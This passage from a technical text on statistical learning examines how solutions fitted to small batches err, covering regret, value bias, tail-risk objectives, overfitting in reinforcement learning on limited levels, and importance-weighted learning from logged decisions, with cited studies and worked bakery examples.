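| Value bias | 1/(2n) | 0.103 | 0.0508 | 0.0252 | 0.0100 |
| Optimism | 1/n | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.0526 | 0.0204 |

*Exact values for exponential gaps with mean 1, beside the approximations for large n.*

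At n = 50 every approximation is within about 4% of the exact value. At n = 5 the value bias and the expected regret are both approximated as 0.1, which is still good for the value bias but about a third too low for the expected regret. The difference comes from batches with unusually short gaps. About 11% of batches of five give a rate more than twice the true one, while only 3% give a rate below half of it, and the true loss at a very high rate is large. The expected squared error of θ̂ is infinite with two gaps, and the expected regret is also infinite with a single gap, although the value bias is then only 0.58. Jiang and Pananjady warn more generally that the distribution of a batch solution can approach a normal one as n grows even though its expected squared error is infinite at a given n.

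### How much the displacement matters

Most of the regret in this example comes from scatter. If every batch of five gave exactly the average solution, 1.25, the regret would be 0.027 instead of 0.147. Multiplying θ̂ by (n − 1)/n removes the displacement, but at n = 5 it only lowers the expected regret to 0.120. The displacement matters even less in large batches, because the regret depends on its square, which shrinks as 1/n².

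Displacement also depends on which parameter the learner estimates. If the baker estimates the mean gap μ = 1/θ instead of the rate, the loss becomes x/μ + ln μ, and the batch solution is x̄, which has no displacement. In the formula, the covariance term is now −2/n and the asymmetry term is 2/n, so they cancel. Every batch still leads to the same fitted distribution as before, with the same regret and value bias. In *Bias in parametric estimation*, a review of methods for reducing displacement, Kosmidis (2013) cautions that removing it from one version of a parameter can increase it in another.

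The error in a learned parameter can still do real damage when people use the parameter itself. Kosmidis fits a model with 12 parameters to 32 measurements of how much gasoline is distilled from crude oil. One parameter, the precision, describes how closely the results cluster around the model's predictions. He takes the fitted model as the truth, simulates 50,000 new data sets from it and fits the model to each one. On average, the estimated precision is about 300 above its true value of 440 in the simulation. The average errors in the other 11 parameters are 0.01 or less. But the overestimated precision makes the confidence intervals for those parameters too narrow, so the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only about 87% of the time.

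Averaging the solutions from many small batches reduces their scatter but leaves their displacement unchanged. Engineers do this when a data set is too large for one computer. They divide N examples among m machines, each machine minimises its own batch objective over n = N/m examples, and the solutions are averaged. Zhang and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the average by a term of order 1/N, for the scatter, plus one of order 1/n², for the squared displacement. Rosenblatt and Nadler find that, to leading order, the displacement of the average is m times that of a single solution fitted to all N examples.

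Treating 50 recorded gaps as one batch gives an average estimated rate of 1.020, with a standard deviation of 0.147. Splitting them into ten batches of five and averaging the solutions gives 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.228. Using a thousand batches of five reduces the standard deviation to 0.023 but leaves the average at 1.25, so the result would look precise but be 25% too high. For the squared loss, by contrast, averaging the solutions from equal-sized batches gives exactly the solution for the combined records.

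In their simulations with 50 parameters, Rosenblatt and Nadler found that splitting the data across machines reduced accuracy only slightly in linear models but could reduce it substantially in non-linear models when each machine had few examples.

Researchers have long studied the displacement, even though it is a small part of the regret in large batches. Kosmidis traces the general formula for its 1/n term in maximum likelihood problems to Cox and Snell (1968). *On unbiased estimators for functions of the rate parameter* (2025) constructs estimators with no displacement for several functions of the exponential rate. Yano (2026), in *Invariant Measures as Estimators*, derives expansions for a much wider class of estimators and uses them to remove the 1/n term even in models where no Bayesian prior can.

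### What a larger batch buys

In a regular problem with enough examples, the typical distance between θ̂ and θ* falls in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling the batch reduces it by about 29%, and getting ten times closer to θ* takes a hundred times as many examples. Expected regret, value bias, optimism and any displacement fall faster, in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the batch halves them.

Each doubling of the sample reduces expected regret by less than the one before. Going from four days of records to eight cuts the baker's expected daily regret by 0.0625, while going from eight to sixteen cuts it by 0.031. When the sample is very small, expected regret can fall faster than the rates suggest. In the exponential example, going from five gaps to ten cuts it by 59%, because extremely high estimates become rarer.

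The number of examples needed before the errors follow the predicted normal distribution depends on the problem. Jiang and Pananjady study a quadratic problem with two parameters, where the true curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The curvature varies from example to example, and in the weaker direction it is either about 5.5 or about −3.5. They ran stochastic gradient descent on freshly drawn examples, averaged its successive solutions, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. The errors began to resemble the predicted normal distribution only at about a million examples.

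They report similar difficulties for the batch minimiser, which arise at the step that replaces the batch curvature with H. In about 13% of batches of 20 examples from this problem, the average curvature is negative in some direction. The batch objective then falls without limit in that direction and has no minimiser.

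## When the error shrinks faster, slower or not at all

Expected regret falls as 1/n when the true objective is smooth, has a single curved minimum and is a plain average, and when there are far more examples than parameters. Many practical problems lack at least one of these properties, and their expected regret can fall exponentially, fall as slowly as 1/√n, or persist however much data the learner collects.

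### A clear winner on a short list

When a learner chooses from a finite list, the choice is either right or wrong, so the expected regret depends on the probability of a wrong choice. *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* proves that this probability falls exponentially in n. Let α be the gap in true loss between the best option and the runner-up. If every batch loss is less than α/2 from the corresponding true loss, the best option also has the lowest batch loss. For each option, the probability of a larger error falls exponentially, provided that extreme losses are rare enough. The probability of a wrong choice is at most the sum of these probabilities over the list, so it falls exponentially too.

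Suppose a learner chooses between two options using a batch of n examples. Let Δ be the average extra loss of the worse option on one example, and let s be the standard deviation of that extra loss. The learner chooses wrongly if the extra loss averaged over the batch is negative. With normal errors, the probability of this is Φ(−Δ√n/s). If Δ is half of s, the learner is wrong 16% of the time with four examples, 2.3% with 16, and 0.13% with 36.

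The exponential decline can start late. The baker's new flour supplier charges 1 more on most deliveries and 5 less on one in ten. The chance of wrongly switching rises from 10% after one delivery to 41% after five, because one cheap delivery outweighs up to four expensive ones. It falls to about 2% after a hundred deliveries.

Kleywegt and Shapiro construct a problem with three options in which a small batch never leads to the right choice. In one version, the first option normally costs −1, the second 0 and the third 2. With probability 1/101 a rare event occurs, and the costs are then 200, 0 and −100. The second option is best, with a true loss of 0, compared with 0.99 for each of the others. If the rare event is missing from the batch, the first option looks best. If it occurs once in a batch of 50 examples or fewer, the third option looks best, because the gain of 100 exceeds the total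 cost of the other examples, which is at most 98.

A learner with 50 examples therefore always chooses wrongly, and solving a thousand separate batches of 50 does not help. With 100 examples the learner finds the best option 37% of the time, and with 1,000 about 97% of the time. As the event becomes rarer and its costs correspondingly larger, the number of examples needed grows without limit, even though there are still only three options. Kleywegt and Shapiro add that the exponential rate depends on quantities that nobody can calculate before solving the problem, so a learner can't use the theorem to decide how many examples to collect.

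### Two options that are nearly tied

The expected regret from choosing between two options is the gap multiplied by the probability of missing it:

expected regret = Δ · Φ(−Δ√n/s).

The learner rarely chooses wrongly when the gap is large, and a wrong choice makes almost no difference when the gap is tiny. Expected regret is highest in between, reaching 0.17 s/√n at a gap of about 0.75 standard errors (0.75 s/√n), where the learner chooses wrongly 23% of the time.

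| Gap Δ, in units of s | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.0000001 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.00008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.0046 | 0.0038 |
| Worst gap for each n | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.0054 |

*Expected regret in units of s, for two options with normal errors.*

For any particular gap, the regret eventually falls exponentially. But someone who doesn't know the gap can only rely on the last row, which falls as 1/√n. With a gap of 0.01, increasing the sample from 10 examples to 1,000 removes less than a quarter of the regret, though the regret was already small.

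### How much to stock

The standard example in operations research of learning from few records is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller decides how much to stock before knowing the demand. Suppose the baker loses one unit of money for each unsold loaf and each missed sale, and demand is always between 0 and 100 loaves. The best order is the median of demand, and the batch solution is the median demand over the recorded days.

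This problem splits into 100 yes-or-no choices, one for each loaf. Baking the sixtieth loaf is worthwhile if demand reaches 60 on more than half of all days. The baker has to judge this from the recorded days, and the expected loss from doing so is largest when the true proportion is close to a half but not equal to it. The worst possible demand distribution puts every loaf at its most harmful gap from a half at the same time, which happens when there are either 100 customers or none. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, only the loaves near the median are in doubt.

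| Days on record | Evenly spread demand | Worst demand distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

*Expected regret per day. With evenly spread demand, the best possible order costs 25 a day.*

The middle column approaches the regular 1/n rate, and the last column approaches 17/√n, which is the near-tie coefficient of 0.17 multiplied by 100 loaves. Besbes and Rieger (2026) summarise the research on this problem in *Beyond Expected Profit*. They credit Besbes and Mouchtaki with an exact formula for the worst-case regret at every batch size, in which the hardest distributions are also all-or-nothing. They report that relatively few observations can lead to effective decisions when the aim is to minimise expected cost.

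That conclusion depends on the two costs being of similar size. Suppose a missed sale costs 99 and an unsold loaf still costs 1. The baker should then meet demand on 99% of days, but ten days of records contain almost no information about the busiest 1%, and the batch solution is the highest demand on record. With evenly spread demand, the best order costs 49.5 a day and the expected regret is 67, whereas the large-batch formula for regular problems would give a regret of about 5.

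### Nearly as many parameters as examples

Linear regression shows what happens as the number of parameters, d, approaches n. Let y be a weighted sum of d independent standard normal inputs plus noise of variance 1, and let the loss be the squared prediction error, without the factor of one half used for the baker. The lowest true loss is 1. A learner who fits all d weights by least squares has

expected batch loss = 1 − d/n,

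expected loss on new data = (n − 1)/(n − d − 1).

The first formula holds because d free weights can fit a fraction d/n of the noise. The second follows from the errors in the weights, which have covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix of recorded inputs. The trace of this covariance averages d/(n − d − 1).

| Parameters, d | Batch loss | Loss on new data | Expected regret | Regular approximation, d/n |
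|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 0.9 |

*Averages for linear regression with n = 100.*

The value bias is exactly d/n throughout, so the regular approximation stays correct for the batch score. It fails for the regret because it replaces the curvature of the batch objective with the true curvature. With 90 parameters and 100 examples, some combinations of inputs hardly vary within the batch. The batch objective is nearly flat in those directions, with less than 1% of the true curvature, so a little noise moves the solution far. New examples do vary in those directions, so the wrong weights produce large errors on them. With 98 parameters the expected loss on new data is 99, and with 99 parameters it is infinite.

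### More parameters than examples

Beyond d = n, infinitely many solutions fit the batch perfectly, and the loss on new data depends on which of them the learner finds. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the same regression problem, its expected loss on new data is

1 + n/(d − n − 1) + (1 − n/d)‖θ₀‖²,

where ‖θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. If that sum is 1 and n = 100, the loss is 12.2 with 110 parameters, 2.5 with 200 and 2.01 with 1,000. *Double descent* is the name for the whole pattern in which the loss on new data falls as a model grows, rises towards a peak where the model can just fit the batch, and then falls again.

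The second fall occurs because a learner with more inputs can fit the same noise with smaller weights, and smaller wrong weights cause less error on new data. But the third term of the formula grows at the same time, because the 100 examples determine the weights in only 100 directions and the smallest solution sets them to zero in all the others. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 2 here, and the learner does no better with 1,000 parameters, even though it is past the peak.

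The loss on new data depends on how the signal and the noise are spread over the inputs. In the ten-parameter problem, that loss is 1.11. If the squared true weights sum to 1, adding 10,000 inputs that are unrelated to y and have a variance of only 1/10,000 each raises the expected loss to only about 1.12, even though the smallest solution now fits all 100 examples perfectly.

The weak inputs give every example an almost unique pattern, and the learner uses these patterns to fit each example's noise. A new example's pattern is nearly uncorrelated with those in the training sample, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. The weak inputs also act like a slight ridge penalty on the ten useful weights. Statisticians call such a harmless perfect fit *benign overfitting*.

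In linear regression, the effect has three requirements. The signal must lie in a few strong directions, far fewer than n. There must be many weak directions to absorb the noise, far more than n, with none of them dominant. The optimiser must also find a solution with small weights, because other perfect fits can be arbitrarily bad. If all 10,010 inputs had variance 1 instead, the loss on new data would be 2.0, even though the parameter count would be the same and the batch loss would still be zero.

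The value bias is 1 in both cases, the maximum for nonnegative losses, so the batch loss is worthless as a score. But the regret is 0.12 in one case and 1.0 in the other.

### A batch objective with no minimum

The batches without a minimiser in the two-parameter problem of Jiang and Pananjady have a simpler counterpart with one parameter and the loss

ℓ(θ, (a, b)) = aθ²/2 + bθ,

where a is normal with mean 1 and b with mean −1, both with variance 1. The true objective is θ²/2 − θ, which has its minimum at θ* = 1. The batch objective has the average of the sampled a's as its curvature. If that average is negative, there is no minimiser.

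The probability that the batch's average curvature is negative is Φ(−√n), which is 16% for one example, 2.3% for four and about one in 3.5 million for 25. The expected squared error is still infinite at every n, even if batches with negative average curvature are excluded, because a positive average curvature very close to zero makes the solution extremely large. The chance that the curvature lies between 0 and some small ε is proportional to ε, but the squared error at a curvature of ε is proportional to 1/ε². As ε shrinks, the squared error grows faster than the probability falls, so the average diverges.

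With 25 examples, the typical distance between θ̂ and θ* is still about 0.28, as the regular formula predicts. A thousand runs of the procedure will almost certainly include none of the batches that make the expectation infinite. If θ has to lie between −10 and 10, these batches add almost nothing to the average error. The infinite expectation therefore poorly describes what happens at n = 25, but it reflects a real problem at n = 4.

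Jiang and Pananjady also show that some of the difficulty comes from the data, not the method. If the true curvature is μ and the curvature of single examples has standard deviation ζ, no method can distinguish the true objective from a flat line with fewer than roughly ζ²/μ² examples. For quadratic problems with more data than that, they give an algorithm that uses fresh examples and has a finite expected squared error close to the lowest possible.

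### Objectives that are not plain averages

Fresh sampling removes the bias only if the objective is an ordinary average loss. Some objectives depend on the distribution of outcomes in a more complicated way, so a new batch gives a biased estimate even for a solution fixed in advance. In the simplest case, the objective is the square of an expected value. The square of the batch mean is then too high on average by the variance divided by the batch size n, and redrawing the batch at every step does not remove this error.

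Multiplying values from two different examples avoids this bias, since the expected product of independent values is the product of their expectations. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward) in which the difference is large. Some training methods divide the influence of each attempt by the number of steps it took. In the example, a policy fails after 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds in one step with probability 0.1 and succeeds after 100 steps with probability 0.8. The average update makes the quick success more likely, but it takes so much probability from the slow success that failure also becomes more likely.

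To detect this, an engineer can estimate how much the average update changes the success rate. This change is a combination of products of expected values. If the engineer estimates all the factors from the same attempts, the estimate has the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49, so a harmful update looks like an improvement. If each factor comes from a different attempt, the estimate is correct on average with as few as three attempts.

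Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on an objective for which they had no such unbiased estimate. *Cumulative prospect theory*, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people evaluate gambles. They judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, and they give too much weight to small probabilities. The value of a gamble that only has gains is

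∫ w(P(U > z)) dz,

where U is the utility of the reward and w is the function that distorts the probabilities. If w(p) = p, this is the expected utility. Otherwise the slope of the objective depends on the entire distribution of rewards under the current policy. Lepel and Barakat's algorithm draws new attempts at every step, but it has to replace each probability with the fraction it observes in the batch. They note that this makes the estimated slope biased in general, and their proof that the algorithm converges lets the batches grow without limit.

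One function from the experiments shows how large the bias can be. Its slope is 9 up to p = 0.1 and 1/9 after that, so a 10% chance counts as 90%. Suppose the true probability is exactly 0.1. An observed fraction that is too low reduces the distorted value sharply, while one that is too high barely raises it. The estimate therefore averages 0.59 with ten attempts and 0.79 with a hundred, instead of the correct 0.9. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√n because the kink is exactly at the true probability. With a smooth w, it would shrink as 1/n.

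In one experiment, Lepel and Barakat used a function that concentrates on the best 10% of outcomes. The policy chose one of two actions at random, and the best probability for the first action was 0.8. For each batch size, they trained the policy 100 times, for 1,000 steps each time. The learned probability was typically below 0.8 but approached it as the batches grew, and the error appeared to be of order 1/√(batch size).

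Lepel and Barakat attribute the direction of the error to the same asymmetry, in which underestimating the chance of a good outcome has a stronger effect than overestimating it. They took the rate from simulation results on a single toy problem and did not prove it. Their implementation also used the same attempts to estimate the distribution and to take the step, which can add bias of the kind Schwab describes. In their other experiments, batches of 5 to 32 attempts worked well.

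### Tail risk

People who worry about rare disasters often minimise the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 10% of cases. With ten examples, the obvious estimate of that average is the largest of the ten losses. If losses are standard normal, the largest of ten averages 1.54, but the true CVaR is 1.75. The estimate is too low because CVaR is itself the minimum of an average:

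CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)]/q },

where q is the size of the tail, here 0.1. Estimating it from a batch therefore has a value bias even if θ is fixed. But the same formula offers a way out for training. A learner who treats t as one more parameter is minimising a plain average over θ and t together, and fresh sampling works again.

Tail risk has another effect, which remains even if the learner evaluates every solution perfectly. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) considers a company that applies one learning rule in many places, each with its own batch, and pools all the losses. The worst losses in the pool come partly from unlucky days and partly from unlucky batches. The paper splits the regret in this pooled CVaR into two parts. The *post-sample regret* is how much worse the chosen solutions are than the best one, on average, when each is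 judged only on future outcomes. The *sample-risk premium* is the additional tail risk in the pool. With an expected loss, the premium is always zero because the average of the batches' expected losses is the expected loss of the whole pool.

An example with two actions and a tail of one half illustrates the premium. The first action always has a loss of 1. The second has a loss of 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, so its worst half consists equally of 2s and 0s and also averages 1. Both actions are therefore optimal. Now suppose a rule chooses the first action if the first example in the batch is a 2, and the second action otherwise. The pooled losses are 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16, and their worst half averages 1.25. The premium is 0.25 at every n, even though the rule always chooses an optimal action, because pooling replaces some of the 0s in the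 worst half with 1s.

Minimising the batch objective can have the same effect as this rule, which may look contrived because it uses only one of its examples. Besbes and Rieger show this for the newsvendor in *Beyond Expected Profit*. Suppose 100 customers come to a bakery with probability 3/4 and nobody comes otherwise, and each loaf earns 1 if sold and loses 1 if not. If the baker makes 100 loaves, the worst half of days is split equally between losses of 100 and gains of 100, so its average profit is zero. Baking nothing also gives zero.

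Both orders are optimal, so the choice between them depends on whether more or fewer than a quarter of the recorded days were empty. As n grows, each order is chosen for about half of all batches. One eighth of the pooled days then have a loss of 100 and three eighths have a loss of zero, so the average loss in the worst half is 25. More records don't reduce this average, but it would be zero for a baker who always baked 100 loaves.

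Whether this should count as an error depends on whose risk matters. A baker with one shop and one batch has an optimal order and no reason to regret it. Someone who owned a thousand shops, and based each shop's order on that shop's own records, would see the 25 in the pooled accounts.

The premium need not persist when there is a single best solution. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* gives conditions under which θ̂ approaches θ* at the usual 1/√n rate and both parts of the regret shrink as 1/n. The premium can still be much larger than the post-sample regret. For squared loss and lognormal outcomes (strongly skewed, with occasional very high values), the ratio of the two tends to about 3,900 as n grows if the tail is the worst 1%. In the simulations with bounded outcomes, the premium made up about 74% to 94% of the regret.

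The premium shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, if the tail begins exactly at a value that has positive probability and that changes with the solution. The newsvendor's profit has such a value, because profit is the same on every day the stock sells out. With evenly spread demand, the premium accounts for 76% of the regret at n = 110 and 95% at n = 1,630.

For the newsvendor, no rule can remove the problem for every demand distribution. Under an expected cost, the worst-case regret of the best possible rule falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many records. With the pooled CVaR, Besbes and Rieger prove that it falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many. They achieve this rate by averaging about n^(3/4) neighbouring recorded demands close to the one that the batch solution would pick. The averaged order is slightly biased, but it varies less from one batch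 to the next.

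## Policies trained on fixed environments or logged decisions

In the baker's problem, an example was a single day's demand. When θ is a policy that acts over many steps, an example x is a whole environment (the world in which the policy acts, such as one level of a video game) or a whole episode (one run from start to finish). ℓ(θ, x) is the total loss from everything the policy does there. If the learner maximises a reward, the loss is the reward with its sign reversed. The batch size n is the number of different environments, not the number of steps, so a learner that plays a hundred levels for a billion steps has n = 100.

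A policy also observes its surroundings, so it may recognise an environment and repeat the actions that worked there. Suppose every maze has ten forks, a sign at each fork shows the right way, and each maze has its own wallpaper. One policy follows the signs, while another recognises the wallpaper and repeats a stored list of turns. Both get through every maze in the batch, so both have the lowest possible batch loss. In a new maze, the first policy still succeeds, but the second has no stored list and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through if it guesses at each fork.

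These two policies score the same on the batch objective, so the outcome depends on which one the optimiser finds first. Adding mazes makes memorising harder. Memorising a hundred mazes requires storing a thousand turns, and memorising a hundred thousand requires storing a million, while the rule about signs stays the same.

### Policy search with fixed random numbers

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first published in 2000) replaces a simulator's randomness with a fixed batch of random numbers. A simulator normally draws its own random numbers, so the same policy gets a different score on every run. The simulator in *PEGASUS* instead takes a state s, an action a and a random number p between 0 and 1 as inputs, and returns the next state g(s, a, p). If an action should lead to a fall a third of the time, g returns a fall whenever p is at most 1/3.

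The learner draws m *scenarios*, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers for the later steps, and keeps them for the whole search. A given policy then always passes through the same states in a given scenario. Its average score over the m scenarios is therefore a deterministic function of θ, which the learner can optimise with any standard method. This average is the batch objective with n = m.

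The lists must be finite. Ng and Jordan discount rewards by a factor γ per step, so distant rewards hardly count. If no reward exceeds R, stopping after log_γ(ε(1 − γ)/2R) steps changes a policy's value by at most ε/2. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 757 steps.

Their sample bound covers all the policies in a class at once. For problems with two actions, let d be the largest number of states on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions (its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's estimated value is within ε of its true value, provided that m exceeds some polynomial in d, R/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and log(1/δ). The policy with the best estimate is then at most 2ε worse than the best policy in the class, because its own estimate can be ε too high and the best policy's ε too low. The bound does not depend on the number of possible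 states. The theorem shows only how the required number of scenarios grows, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate how many a particular problem needs.

With infinitely many actions, the guarantee can fail even for policies that always take the same action. In Ng and Jordan's counterexample, every action wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true value of zero. In the simulator, each action has a different set of losing numbers, with total length one half, and the action loses when the random number p falls in its set. For any m random numbers, some action's losing set contains none of them. That action wins in every scenario, so its estimated value is 1 however large m is.

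If the simulator used the same losing set for every action, the game would be the same, but all the actions would win and lose together. Their errors would then be perfectly correlated, and the value bias would disappear. For infinite action sets, Ng and Jordan's theorem therefore limits the complexity of the policies and the simulator in combination. They also tested this on a small grid maze with 65,536 possible policies, where scrambling the random numbers separately for each state and action made the chosen policies slightly worse.

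In a harder test, a simulated cyclist had to reach a goal one kilometre away. The policy used 30 weights to calculate the force on the handlebars and the rider's lean from 15 features of the bicycle's state. Ng and Jordan trained it on only 30 scenarios. They ran the training ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 new rides. The longest of the 500 routes was about 1.07 km, compared with typical routes of about 7 km in earlier work.

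Linear regression generalises very poorly when it has as many parameters as examples. The problem is probably less severe in the bicycle task because each scenario contains up to 500 steps with new noise at each one, and because the policy's 15 features provide little information for identifying a scenario.

### Video games with a limited number of levels

Memorisation is much easier for a neural network that sees the whole screen. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this memorisation in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) using CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far end of the level. A program can generate any number of levels. The researchers trained policies for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator.

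They reported success rates. The table shows the corresponding failure rates, so lower is better.

| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 33.2 | 0.6 | 33.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 27.5 | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| 4,000 | 9.8 | 21.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 16,000 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
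| Unlimited | 9.1 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

*Percentage of CoinRun levels failed, averaged over five training runs.*

Trained on 100 levels, the policy plays each one roughly 20,000 times and fails almost none of them, but it fails a third of new levels. The gap between these failure rates does not shrink at the 1/n rate of regular problems. For the deeper network, it shrinks only about 2.5-fold between 100 and 1,000 levels, then about sevenfold between 1,000 and 4,000. A shift from memorising levels to learning general skills would produce this pattern, but the failure rates alone can't establish that it happened.

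Another result points to memorisation. Replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones during training disrupts any memorised sequence, and it improved results on new levels more than standard remedies such as penalising large weights. The runs with random actions were twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison is not exact.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. They trained policies on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In almost every game the policies strongly overfitted the small sets, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. Larger networks, with up to about 16 times as many parameters, did better on new levels, so parameter count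 is a poor predictor of overfitting here.

In one variant, the policy always played the levels in the same order and returned to the first level after every failure. It rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games it became competent at the first few levels, which looked like progress, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

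### Why training scores rose with more levels

In some games, policies trained on more levels also scored better on the training levels themselves. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The average score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2.

This is consistent with the theorem that value bias cannot grow with n. The theorem implies that the best achievable training score cannot rise on average as levels are added, but these policies scored far below the best achievable. In a longer run with unlimited levels, a policy reached about 20 points per level after 6 billion steps. That policy would also average about 20 on a typical set of 1,600 levels, nearly twice what the learner achieved after 2 billion steps of training on such a set.

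The rise therefore comes from better optimisation. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to an "implicit curriculum", in which the levels vary in difficulty and a skill learned on one level helps the policy with others. A policy trained on few levels can improve its score by memorising them, which doesn't help elsewhere, but training on many levels makes it more likely to learn skills that work across the training set. This explanation fits the scores, but the experiments did not test it separately.

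Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, traces part of the memorisation to the early phase of training, when the network has to fit predictions that have little structure. Lyle proposes distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the finished one. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, trained policies to imitate recorded episodes. In two Procgen games, the variety of the recordings mattered more than their quality. This is what one would expect if n is the number of levels, because recordings of near-perfect play on a few levels are still a small sample.

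### Learning from a log of past decisions

Sometimes the learner cannot try out a new policy and only has a log of what an old policy did. Suppose the bakery's website shows each visitor one of ten breads, chosen at random, and records whether the visitor buys it. The log contains nothing about whether that visitor would have bought any of the other nine.

The usual solution is *importance weighting*. For visitor x and bread a, let π₀(a|x) be the old policy's probability of showing that bread and π_θ(a|x) the new policy's. The learner multiplies the recorded loss c by the ratio of the two:

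ℓ(θ, (x, a, c)) = c · π_θ(a|x)/π₀(a|x).

The old policy shows bread a with probability π₀(a|x), which cancels the denominator when the learner averages over breads and leaves the expected loss under the new policy. The average weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of L(θ) for any policy fixed in advance, as long as the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

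The estimate can be badly wrong when the learner optimises it. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that with non-negative losses, a policy that avoids every logged action has an estimated loss of zero. This is because every recorded loss gets a weight of zero. No policy can get a lower estimate, and the estimate also has zero variance on the log, so it looks precise.

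Suppose the log covers four visitors, two of whom bought the bread they saw. The table compares three policies under two ways of coding the same outcomes.

| New policy | Average weight | Estimate, losses 0 (sale) and 1 (no sale) | Estimate, losses −1 (sale) and 0 (no sale) | Self-normalised estimate, losses −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows breads at random | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Avoids all four logged breads | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
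| Repeats the two sales, avoids the other two breads | 5 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

Subtracting 1 from every loss should lower every estimate by 1, but it changes which policies look good. After the subtraction, a policy no longer gets a low estimated loss by avoiding the logged actions. However, the policy that repeats the two sales has an estimated loss of −5, although no policy's true loss can be below −1.

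Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, because statisticians call the logged probabilities propensities. It can push the batch loss below the lowest possible loss, which ordinary overfitting cannot do. In their example with k possible actions, the best policy has a true loss of −2, while a policy that copies the log has an estimated loss of −k or lower.

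Their first paper combines three remedies. The learner rescales the losses so that the worst is 0 and the best is −1, so that avoiding the log counts as the worst possible result. It then caps each weight at some maximum M, which limits the reward for copying the log but introduces bias. Finally, it adds a penalty for uncertain estimates and minimises

average capped weighted loss + λ√(V/n),

where V is the variance of the capped weighted losses across the log. The learner has to choose λ with care. If λ is too large, the policy that avoids every logged action wins again, because its estimate and its penalty are both zero.

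They tested the penalty on four labelling tasks, using logs they generated from fully labelled data. The penalty reduced the errors on new items in all four, but by very different amounts. On a task with 22 possible labels, the old policy made 3.45 labelling errors per item. Learning from the log without the penalty reduced this to 2.81, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.20. On another task, with four labels, the penalty only reduced the errors from 0.921 to 0.918. A learner with the full labels made 1.19 and 0.22 errors on these tasks, so the logs were still a poor substitute for full labels.

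The second paper's remedy uses the fact that the weights of any policy fixed in advance average 1 over possible logs. An average far from 1 in a given log, such as 0 or 5, is therefore a warning sign. The *self-normalised* estimate divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights. This is a weighted average of the recorded losses, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every loss shifts it by that constant. Swaminathan and Joachims found that learning with this estimate consistently gave better results than learning with the conventional one. It does not prevent ordinary overfitting. In the table, the policy that repeats two lucky sales gets a perfect −1.

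*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes self-normalisation as a common first choice for evaluating policies. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) lists many alternatives, most of which truncate or smooth the weights. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse an estimate that subtracts a baseline β from every loss before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

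β + average of w(c − β),

where w is the weight. Setting β to the worst possible loss gives the same protection against avoiding the log as Swaminathan and Joachims's rescaling. In large logs, self-normalisation behaves as if β were the policy's true loss. Jeunen and Gupta prove that the β with the lowest variance is at least as accurate in the limit and usually more so, although they still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs. Their theorem applies to a policy that someone chose without looking at the log, so it does not show which estimate is safest to optimise.

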